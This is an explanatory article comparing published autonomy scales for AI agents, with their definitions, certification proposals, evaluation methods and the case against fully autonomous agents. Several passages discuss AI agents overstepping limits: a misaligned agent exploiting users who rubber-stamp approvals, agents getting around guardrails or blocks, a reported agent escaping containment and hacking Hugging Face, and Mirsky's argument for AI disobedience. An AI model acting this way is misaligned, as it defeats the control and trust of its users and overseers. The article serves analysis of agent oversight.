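# Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents

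## What an autonomy scale for AI agents grades

An autonomy scale for AI agents is a ranked list of levels that describe how much an agent does without a person. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model like the ones behind ChatGPT, takes actions as well as writing text, such as searching the web, editing files, running code or clicking through a website on someone's behalf. One agent may ask for permission before every step, while another works for hours and leaves only a log. The levels give people who build, buy or regulate agents a short way to describe how closely an agent is supervised.

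The scales that researchers and companies have published since 2024 do not all grade the same thing. OpenAI's five-stage roadmap, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, grades what an AI system can do, with stages that run from Chatbots to Organizations. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade whether the developer's code or the model decides the program's next step, on levels that run from "simple processor" to "fully autonomous agent". Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another.

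### Agents, tools and users

Feng and colleagues define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. The environment might be a desktop computer, a website or a company's database. The agent acts through tools, which are pieces of software such as a web browser, a calculator or a program that runs code.

Stricter definitions are common. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test these systems, quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and contrasts it with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for software that can make plans to fit its context in unpredictable environments. Such definitions are awkward for grading autonomy because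 they already require an agent to have some independence. They would exclude a system that does nothing until its user tells it to, which Feng and colleagues' wording allows at the bottom of the scale.

Users of these products are confused too. According to Lassiter and Bent's summary, Shome and colleagues (2026) found that participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when they had to take over, and others hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

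Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another program. In their example, someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks a clarifying question, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it did not start the exchange. An agent that checks with its user at every turn has little autonomy under this definition, even if that user is another program and no human is watching either of them.

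### Capability, agency and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do. Researchers usually measure it by the share of test tasks the system completes. OSWorld, one such test for agents, has 369 tasks on ordinary desktop and web software.

Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to mean whatever prompts an action, because they know that many people deny that software can intend anything. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, suggest that AI agents lack the basic features of genuine agency. In practice, an agent's agency grows with its tools. A web browser, for instance, lets it carry out intentions that it could not carry out before.

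Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Roboticists usually mean the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design choice, and the user in their definition may be artificial. Autonomy then depends on such things as whether the program stops for approval and whether the interface lets the user edit the agent's work. The same model can be used in an agent that consults its user before each action or in one that never does. A weak model can also run unattended if the task is simple and well bounded.

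Agency and autonomy are harder to tell apart, and Feng and colleagues use two examples to distinguish them. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it cannot browse the web or access files. But if it runs all day in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, its autonomy is high. A second agent has many tools, but its developer has set it up to keep asking the user for feedback, so it has more agency than the calculator agent and less autonomy.

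Feng and colleagues think of these as two separate ways to govern agents. Taking away an agent's web browser does not make it consult its user more often, and adding an approval step does not reduce what it can do once the user approves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make a similar distinction in different terms. Besides autonomy, they grade "efficacy", the causal effect an agent can have on its surroundings. An agent that can only observe has none, an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades has some, and one that executes trades worth millions of dollars has more. Efficacy depends partly on the agent's tools and partly on where it works. The same ability to change things counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation that someone can reset.

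Unlike Feng and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues do not distinguish autonomy from agency. They describe agents as more or less "autonomous (or agentic)", as though one scale measured both, so anyone comparing the two sets of levels needs to check how each paper uses the terms.

Mixing them up causes practical problems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives organisations a method for sorting their agents into three tiers of risk. It scores an agent on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions, and also records its user-role level from the scale of Feng and colleagues. Any agent at L5, where the user can only read logs and press an off-switch, goes straight into the top tier. If the calculator agent runs that way, it is placed in the same tier as agents that can move money. The rule is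 defensible as a precaution, which is how Liu and colleagues intend it, but it makes the tier a poor guide to how much damage the agent could do.

### Where the scales come from

Engineers were ranking ways to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They focused on supervisory control, in which a computer handles stretches of the work alone while a person monitors it and steps in occasionally. Liu and colleagues trace today's autonomy levels to the ten-level scale in that report. The scale runs from human control to computer autonomy. Shneiderman (2020) objects to this arrangement, in which any increase in computer autonomy reduces human control. He puts automation and human control on two separate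 axes and asks designers to aim for high levels of both.

The objection applies at least partly to agents. If autonomy means the absence of user involvement, a scale of autonomy must have a single dimension, as Feng and colleagues' does. Such a scale cannot show how useful the remaining involvement is. For example, two agents may interrupt their users equally often, but only one may give its user enough information to catch a mistake.

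The best-known descendant of these early levels comes from the car industry. SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, usually called J3016, in 2014. The 2021 version sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, a Level 1 car has one automated function that assists the driver. A Level 2 car combines several functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. A Level 3 car handles all of the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself under those conditions without anyone ready to take over, and a Level 5 car does so under all conditions.

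Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply this scheme to AI agents with few changes. Their levels, A.0 to A.5, grade how much of the work the system does without its principal, the person or people it acts for. At A.1 it can do a single task alone, and at A.2 a range of tasks, under a principal who stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything, with no oversight or control. They do not consider A.5 a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust.

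The levels are less clear for agents than for cars. A car's level describes how much of the driving is automated, but an agent has no such fixed whole to measure against. The calculator agent could be A.1, because it automates one task, or A.5, because it does all of its tasks without oversight. The right level depends on whether "all tasks" means all of the agent's tasks or all of the principal's, which the table does not specify. The scale works about as well for an agent with a narrow, well-defined job as it does for cars, but for a general-purpose assistant, someone first has to define the job.

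The scale most similar to Feng and colleagues' is one that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 as part of "Levels of AGI", a scheme for charting progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. It starts from a baseline with no AI, then gives the AI a different role at each of five levels: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Morris and colleagues say that more capable systems make the higher levels workable, but that designers may have good reason to choose a lower one.

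The two scales are easy to confuse because they use "consultant" for nearly opposite arrangements. Morris and colleagues apply the word to an AI that does substantial work but only when a human calls on it, as when a programmer asks a model for a piece of code. Feng and colleagues apply it to the user, whom the agent consults for preferences and expert knowledge while it plans and carries out the work over a long stretch. The scales also put "consultant" and "collaborator" in opposite order. Morris and colleagues rank the consultant lower, because an AI that only gives advice does less than one that shares the work. Feng and colleagues rank it higher, because the agent does more of the work when the user only gives advice.

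Lassiter and Bent sort autonomy scales along these lines in their survey. They put Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale under the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues' under the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues' under the user's role. They also put under the user's role a four-step scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on policy. On the first step, the system only makes recommendations. On the second, it proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it. On the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and on the fourth, it acts with no human involved. The two middle steps differ in whether the system acts when the human says nothing, which a tester can check quite easily.

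This sorting is useful, but it has no obvious place for Mitchell and colleagues' levels, which describe the program rather than a role or a share of the work. Someone with the code could assign a level without watching a person use the agent.

### Reading the number

The levels are ordered by autonomy but not evenly spaced, so the step from L2 to L3 may be larger or smaller than the step from L3 to L4. In the driving levels, for example, a car gains some functions between Level 1 and Level 2, but the driver keeps driving. Between Level 2 and Level 3, the car takes over all of the driving under certain conditions. An average of levels therefore means little, and a company with one agent at L1 and another at L5 does not have a fleet at L3 in any useful sense.

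Liu and colleagues face a version of this problem. They score each of their twelve risk dimensions from 1 to 3 and average the scores, which treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high. An agent that scored 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven would look safe, so they add a rule that a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, whatever the average. They also space the user-role levels unevenly when converting them to risk, with L1 and L2 as low, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 alone as high. That spacing comes from their judgment about danger, not from the scale itself.

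Numbers also don't translate from one scale to another, so "level 3" in marketing material could mean any of three things. Stage 3 of OpenAI's roadmap, called Agents, describes an AI system's capability. L3 in "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" is a division of labour in which the agent leads and the user advises. The third of Mitchell and colleagues' five levels is the tool call, where the model picks a function and its inputs while the developer's code still controls the sequence.

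A conversion table would not help, because the scales vary independently. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five of their levels with one imaginary agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools, computer and user's request stay the same, so the agent's capability is constant from L1 to L5 and only the user's role changes. An agent's level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale need not follow the user's role either. An agent that writes new code and runs it matches the description of their top level, whether its user comments on every draft or does not monitor it at all. Converting between scales would require facts that the level leaves out, such as which tools the agent has, what the developer's code lets the model decide and when the agent must wait for its user.

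## Autonomy as the role left to the user

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is. They accept that capability and environment influence autonomy but argue that these do not determine it, so agents do not automatically need less supervision as models improve. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated settings, uses both their definition of autonomy and their five levels.

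Feng and colleagues show how the choice would work by describing an imaginary research agent at all five levels. The agent can operate a computer through its screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. It shares the computer with its user, who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

### Five versions of one agent

At L1 the user is an operator and does the long-term planning. For example, the user might decide to look for reports first and data afterwards. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises a report when asked and offers code completions once the user starts on the data. It acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion, and it leaves judgments such as which source to trust to the user. Feng and colleagues think this suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, where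 mistakes have serious consequences and someone must be accountable for them. It also suits people who are trying to learn a skill. Microsoft Copilot is one of their examples of an L1 agent. The agent still has to recognise which choices depend on the user's preferences, which is hard because even a suggested search query affects what the user reads next.

At L2 the user is a collaborator, and both the user and the agent can plan. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over and finish the job. L2 suits work that the agent can't do reliably on its own, or that the user has reasons to keep doing,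 such as practising a language. It also involves more back-and-forth than any other level. Despite its name, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator is an L2 system, so its user is a collaborator, not an operator.

At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work over a long stretch, and asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, is one example. L3 seems best for long projects where the user doesn't want to do the work but has knowledge the agent needs. The agent has to ask at the right moments, and it may need a training period with each user before it does this well.

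L2 and L3 differ in whether the user can change the work directly. Suppose the user doesn't want any statistics until they have seen the research questions. At L2 they delete the statistics step from the plan, while at L3 they message the agent, which regenerates the plan without it. An L3 user can pause the agent, comment on its document and ask it to redo a step, but cannot freely edit what it produces. Free editing is a firmer test than taking control, because Feng and colleagues write only that there "may be" no way to take control at L3. Both versions could run on the same computer with the same files and differ in what the interface lets the user do, which supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision.

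At L4 the user is an approver. Before the work starts, they can list the actions that need their approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent shows them its plan but doesn't ask for feedback. It chooses which datasets to use and contacts the user only when it has failed, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. L4 suits work with many small decisions, where an occasional bad one does little harm. Devin, a software-engineering agent, is one example. One drawback is security, since an L4 agent may store its user's credentials.

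Agents at lower levels also ask for passwords, so a password request alone doesn't show that an agent is at L4. An L4 agent asks only for help with obstacles like this, while an L3 agent also asks for preferences and advice. For example, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while an L4 agent picks a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm. If the user says no, the L4 agent offers other formats to choose from, which is close to asking for a preference. A workable way to distinguish the two levels is by whether the agent makes a decision before it contacts the user.

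Approval is a safeguard only if the user looks at what they are approving. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where a disengaged user accepts whatever the agent proposes. A misaligned agent, whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit this to get approval for risky actions. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft sponsored by the AI benchmarking non-profit MLCommons, proposes a way for financial firms to detect reflexive approval. It has its own tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. To claim T2, a firm needs logs showing that its reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings. The draft also suggests inserting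 harmless but incorrect proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

This is awkward for the thesis because the draft's tier rises even though the developer has changed nothing. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the agent's design, so on their scale an L4 agent is still L4 when its user approves every request without review. Both definitions are defensible, but only the draft's tier reflects how much human judgment goes into the agent's actions.

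At L5 the user is an observer who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. The agent downloads government data, revises its plan as it reads, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report with figures. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way round. Small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

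Feng and colleagues still see a case for L5 in closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They also defend L5 for tasks where the user's input would make the result worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for the user to follow. This second argument is weaker because a user who can't follow the material will also struggle to tell from the logs when to press the off-switch, their only remaining control. Developers would also need to run the task with and without a user to show that involvement makes the result worse, and Feng and colleagues cite no such comparison.

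### Autonomy certificates

If autonomy is a design decision, other people need a way to find out what the developer decided. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. A third party, such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. The certificate would need renewing if the developer later added a tool that could alter a database, or moved the agent to a new environment.

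Certifying an agent's level of autonomy can be useful in systems made of several agents. A group of L1 agents would all wait for someone to give them tasks, while a group of L5 agents might barely communicate and would be hard to steer. A certificate is less useful as a measure of danger, as an example in "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" shows. An L4 agent that can earn money after a single approval is about as risky as an L5 agent that earns it on its own.

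No organisation appears to have issued an autonomy certificate as of December 2026, but companies can get other certificates for their agents. One is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). BSI, a standards body that carries out part of the audit, says AIUC-1 covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks. IT Brief UK reports that the automation company UiPath obtained it after more than 2,000 technical evaluations, with further evaluations due every quarter. In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, an American accountants' body, announced a certification that reviews the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). These schemes cover an agent's safeguards and risks, and don't appear to cap its autonomy.

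The consulting firm Accenture grades the autonomy of agents in its own catalogue, so it is not a third party. Under its *Agent Maturity* scheme, each agent gets one of five levels and a separate certification for performance, security and functionality. Accenture calls the top level the "highest maturity", which makes more autonomy sound better, an idea that Feng and colleagues explicitly reject.

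The draft from Hsu and colleagues is the closest thing to the proposal in "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents". It describes a profile that records an agent's autonomy tier, where it may work, what it may do and which controls contain it. At the highest of three assurance levels, an independent assessor runs the tests, and material changes can void the profile. Each profile covers one deployment at one institution. This improves on a certificate issued to the developer, because a customer can often switch off the approval steps.

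### Measuring the level

Any certificate depends on a reliable way to find an agent's level. In the risk framework of Liu and colleagues, which adopts the scale, whoever fills in the assessment simply selects a level from L1 to L5. Feng and colleagues propose a test that they call an assisted evaluation, which looks for the least user involvement with which an agent reaches a set success rate. It works as follows:

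1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold.
2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches the threshold, it is L5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent. At first the user only approves or rejects actions, as at L4.
4. The user does more in each later round, moving on to consultation (L3) and then to collaboration (L2), and keeps a log of the help they give.
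5. Once the agent reaches the threshold, the evaluator assigns a level from the log.

Five rounds for an L1 agent would be expensive, so an evaluator can start at the level they expect and adjust from there.

In an invented example, an agent succeeds on 62% of tasks alone, 71% with approvals and 84% with consultation. If the threshold is 80%, the agent is L3, because that is the highest level at which it meets the threshold. The same agent, with the same interface, approval steps and tools, would be L4 at a threshold of 70%, L5 at 60%, and L2 or lower at 90%.

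Switching to a better model would have a similar effect. If the new model succeeded on 82% of tasks alone, the agent would move from L3 to L5, even if it still gave its user every chance to comment. The result also depends on the standby user, since an expert's advice will probably raise the score more than a novice's. So the procedure partly measures capability, which the thesis was supposed to set aside.

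The evaluation partly reflects how the developer designed the agent. An agent programmed to wait for approval will stall in the first round, when nobody is there to give it. But the success rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that stalled from one that couldn't do the task, so the evaluator has to check the logs.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) more explicitly measures capability. It defines autonomy as a "capability boundary", the most complex task that an agent can complete without help above a set success rate. Like an assisted evaluation, this measure depends on a success threshold, but it varies the tasks instead of the help.

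Assisted evaluation also doesn't match how the levels are defined. An L5 agent, by definition, gives its user no way to get involved, but passing the first round shows only that the agent didn't need help. A certificate is supposed to state a maximum level, so its issuer would want to know whether the agent stops when it should. The issuer could test this by withholding an approval and seeing whether the agent goes ahead anyway. Assisted evaluation is better suited to the earlier question, also raised by Feng and colleagues, of which level a developer should try to build a case for, because it gives the developer a good idea of how much supervision the agent needs to be useful.

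An agent's code can show what role its design leaves to the user. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, without running any of them. They gave each application a lower, middle or higher autonomy score on five attributes: the actions the agent can take, its environment, how freely its parts interact, whether it consults a human, and how well people can monitor it. Some of this is quick to check, because AutoGen has a human-input setting that makes an agent ask after every step, run until someone tells it to terminate, or never ask. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score on human involvement.

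The scoring has no success threshold, so a better model would not change the scores if the surrounding code stayed the same. The scores are not purely objective, though. Three researchers rated the applications, and their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools from outside the framework. Actions and environment also have more to do with agency, in Feng and colleagues' sense, than with autonomy.

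Feng and colleagues object mainly that code doesn't capture how the user and agent interact. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In two of their applications, one component consulted a human while the components doing the work ran without a human. They also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that tries several search tools before asking, and say the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Code inspection is probably the better starting point for a certificate because it shows what the developer decided, but someone would still have to run the agent to check that its approval steps work.

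### The scale on thirty products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to 30 prominent agents. Kevin Feng is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent test of the scale. The team relied on public information and opened accounts or tried demos where possible, but ran no experiments on how the agents behave. They invited the developers to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

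| Type of product | Level |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise agents, during design | L1 to L2 |
| Enterprise agents, once deployed | L3 to L5 |

Chat assistants score low on autonomy because they typically carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Some browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet, give users little chance to step in before the task is finished. Enterprise agents score differently during setup and in operation because an employee configures the triggers and permissions by hand, perhaps with AI assistance, but the finished agent starts on its own whenever an email arrives or a database changes.

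These figures don't show how autonomous agents are in general, because the Index only included products with at least L2 autonomy. That rule also shows how hard it is to convert between scales. Staufer and colleagues took its wording from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who describe a system that does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and equated this with L2. That description sounds more like L3, where the agent plans and executes most of the work.

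The Index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others had no documented stop option despite running autonomously, including HubSpot's Breeze, which is L5 when it runs on automatic triggers. These four may have an undocumented off-switch. But an off-switch is the only control L5 requires, so an agent without one would fall outside the scale.

Breeze also has more than one level. It is L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent. It requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can configure it to run in the background without approval. ChatGPT's agent mode ranges from L2 to L4, and the wider chat interface goes down to L1 for ordinary questions. In some chat products, a "deep research" mode reaches L3 to L5, so the L1 to L3 range for chat assistants describes ordinary turn-by-turn use.

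Staufer and colleagues point out that people may not realise when a request in the same chat window will lead to real actions on the web. A certificate that gave only the maximum level wouldn't help much. ChatGPT would be certified at L4 or above, but someone asking it a question still wouldn't know whether to expect a text reply or a purchase awaiting their approval. For products like these, a level is only informative if it is given with the mode, the settings and the kind of task.

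## Autonomy as the model's control over the program

A setting can change a user's role, as it does in ChatGPT and Breeze. Mitchell and colleagues base their levels on the program's code, which the user may never see, and use them to argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

### Five levels in code

Mitchell and colleagues adapted the levels from a table in Roucher and colleagues' 2024 introduction to smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents. Mitchell and colleagues also worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Each level has a line of simplified code, in which "llm" usually marks what the language model supplies. Mitchell and colleagues set out who controls what at each level in a Hugging Face blog post, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025).

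| Level | Code fragment | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Everything the program can do, and when |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Everything the program can do, but not when |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Everything the program can do, and when, but not how |
| Multi-step agent | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Which high-level functions exist, but not which ones run, when or how |
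| Fully autonomous agent | `create_and_run_code(user_request)` | Only the definition of the high-level functions |

The library's guide, Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, describes a website that sells surfing trips, and such a site can illustrate all five levels. As a simple processor, the model writes a welcome message and the program displays it. The program does the same thing whatever the model writes. As a router, the model reads a customer's message, and the program opens either a search page or a contact form depending on the model's answer. With a tool call, the model might choose a weather service and supply the date and beach, and the program then runs that one request.

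A multi-step agent can handle a more complicated question. One customer in the guide plans to come on Monday, may not arrive until Wednesday because of a forgotten passport, and wants to surf on Tuesday with cancellation insurance. The model can look up the weather, travel distances and staff availability in whatever order seems useful. After each step, the program adds the result to a memory, which the model reads before deciding whether to continue. At the top level, the model writes a new program that the developer may not have anticipated, perhaps one that compares every combination of dates and instructors, and the computer runs it.

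From one level to the next, the model can lose one kind of control as it gains another. A router's model decides when each function runs, but at the tool-call level the developer makes that decision again and the model decides how the function runs. Mitchell and colleagues see the important break between the fourth level and the highest. At the first four levels, the developer controls the code that the agent can use and could, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. At the highest level, the agent can write new code and might find a way to communicate with them that nobody had thought to block.

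### The argument and its evidence

Mitchell and colleagues' case against fully autonomous agents has four premises:

1. Agents at higher levels leave people with less control.
2. Risks to people grow as people give up control.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code can override the limits that people set.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would make up for this.

They conclude that nobody should develop such agents. But in the Hugging Face post they accept that the benefits of semi-autonomous agents may outweigh the risks, depending on the tasks available to the agent and how people control it.

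Most of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence concerns the link between control and risk. They review 14 values, such as accuracy, efficiency and trust, and consider how higher levels of autonomy affect each one. Some risks come from the underlying model, so even a simple processor has them. False information is one, although they expect it to get worse at higher levels too. Other risks come mainly from autonomy and grow with it. For a few values, more autonomy could help or harm. For instance, an accurate agent saves more time when it does more of the work, but an inaccurate one creates more errors for people to find and fix.

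Safety is their main concern. Steps that are harmless one at a time could combine into harm that nobody predicted, and an agent might design a process that gets around a guardrail. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has the same control as its user. It could delete files, impersonate the user on social media or spend money on a stored credit card without setting off a warning.

One security concern is that attackers could hijack an agent to steal data or automate attacks at scale. Privacy is another concern, because users may tell an agent where they are going and who they are meeting, and may give it their contacts and calendar. An agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details about them.

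The privacy example depends more on the agent's access than on its level, because a single tool call is enough to post a private conversation. The same is true of another of their examples, an agent that could drain the bank account it uses for shopping. That risk would fall if a developer raised the agent's level but removed its access to the account.

Mitchell and colleagues based their review on earlier research and companies' product descriptions, and did not measure how much harm agents cause at each level. Sorting the risks also involved judgment. They class the risks of humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy in the main review, but as possibly rising or falling in the appendix. Several appendix entries for the top level are worst cases, such as unrestricted access to data, which an agent that writes code on an isolated computer would not have. The review gives good reasons to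 expect more risk at higher levels, but it can't show how much more, or whether the increase is steady.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a historical false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. The paper dates this to 1980, but its footnote cites an article about a 1979 scare at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI and nuclear decisions, also lists a 1979 NORAD false alarm. Either the year or the footnote is probably wrong, or the paper has merged two events.

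The date doesn't affect the argument much. A bigger problem is that the warning computers were most like a simple processor, since they gave people information and left the decision to them. The story is a good reason to have a person check before an irreversible action, but it has little to do with whether a program can write its own code.

### Whose control?

Mitchell and colleagues write that risks grow as users cede more control, but their levels mostly describe how much control developers cede, and the two amounts can differ.

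Suppose a coding agent writes one command at a time and waits for its user to accept, edit or reject each one. The agent creates and runs new code, so it matches the fragment for a fully autonomous agent. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is near the bottom, at L1 if the user also directs the work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses a scale based on approval and puts a coding assistant like this at Level 1, just above systems that can't act.

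Suppose a company processes refund claims overnight. A model labels each claim valid or invalid, and the developer's code pays the valid ones and rejects the rest. This system is a router, the second-lowest program-control level. But if the employee who starts it can only read the logs and switch it off, the system is L5 on the user-role scale.

| | Coding agent that asks before every command | Overnight refund program |
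|---|---|---|
| Program-control level | Fully autonomous agent | Router |
| User-role level | L1, if the user directs the work | L5 |
| What limits the harm | The user can refuse a command | The program can only pay or reject |

The refund program could wrongly reject thousands of claims before anyone notices, even though it can only do what its developer foresaw. The coding agent might propose deleting the company's database, but its user could say no. Which is riskier depends on things like the money at stake and whether the user reads the commands. A ban based on the code fragments would cover the coding agent but not the refund program, which seems wrong if the aim is to keep people in control.

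### What "fully autonomous" covers

Mitchell and colleagues could avoid this result by relying on their text rather than their table. The text describes a fully autonomous agent as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", a condition missing from the table. The Hugging Face post has a similar condition, "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer", and adds that such an agent could override all human control.

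The condition matters because agents that write and run code are now common. In the smolagents library, the default agent writes its tool calls in Python, according to Hugging Face's reference pages. The guide's version of the levels puts "Code Agents" in the top row but doesn't call them fully autonomous. The code need not run freely, since Hugging Face's *Python code executors* describes software that runs it "in a controlled environment".

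If the table's definition is right, the argument applies to many coding agents, including the default one in the library made by the authors' company. The premise that these agents can override human limits would also be false for many of them, because a secure environment restricts what any program can do, including one the model wrote. If the text's definition is right, the premise is nearly true by definition, and the argument applies to far fewer systems.

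The narrower definition is easier to defend but harder to apply, because someone has to check whether the constraints hold, and sometimes they don't. The OECD's incident summary, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. A developer could therefore believe an agent is constrained and learn otherwise only when it escapes.

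### Is there a benefit?

The premise that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with the review of values. Mitchell and colleagues say there that higher levels may bring more benefit for assistiveness, efficiency, equity and relevance, and that some people would add sustainability. For the top level, their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems. They may mean that no benefit is large enough to justify the risk, but that weaker claim requires comparing the benefits with the risks, which they don't do.

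The Hugging Face guide gives practical reasons for letting models write their actions as code. A program can combine several actions, reuse them later and store results that are awkward to handle, such as images. Models' training data also includes plenty of good code. These are advantages of the top row, but a code-writing agent in a secure environment has them too. On the narrower definition, Mitchell and colleagues only have to show that little is gained by letting an agent go beyond its constraints.

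Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes override instructions, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step in front of a car. In one example, a warehouse robot that normally has to stay inside a fence might break through it during a fire to take explosive materials away. Exceeding the limit would be useful in that case, though a developer who had thought of fires could have programmed the exception in advance. A general freedom to break limits would help in emergencies that nobody foresaw, but only if the agent could recognise them reliably.

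Mitchell and colleagues respond to two views that oppose their own. The first is that there is no need to distinguish levels of agent. They reply that most research and marketing makes no such distinction, which has left people confused about what an agent is, and that the levels help by singling out the most worrying kind. The second view is that full autonomy is worth pursuing. Its supporters say fully autonomous agents could teach us about human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

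That reply also depends on the narrower definition, because an AGI would presumably be able to write and run code, which would put it in the top row of the table however closely people supervised it. The reply works only if developers can separate general intelligence from full autonomy. Feng and colleagues would probably agree that they can, since they treat autonomy as a design decision, but someone who thinks a general intelligence would inevitably set its own goals would disagree.

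### Goals and oversight

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different definition in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They take three levels from a 1990 model by Zeigler. A first-level system achieves objectives someone has set, a second-level system adapts to changes in its environment, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. The coding agent that asks before every command meets neither condition, since its user sets the objective and checks the work.

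Including oversight in the definition avoids the problem with the code fragments, but it also makes the levels less important. Adewumi and colleagues say that autonomous weapons at the second level would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if they lacked responsible oversight. In that example, the danger comes from the missing oversight, and the weapon doesn't need goals of its own.

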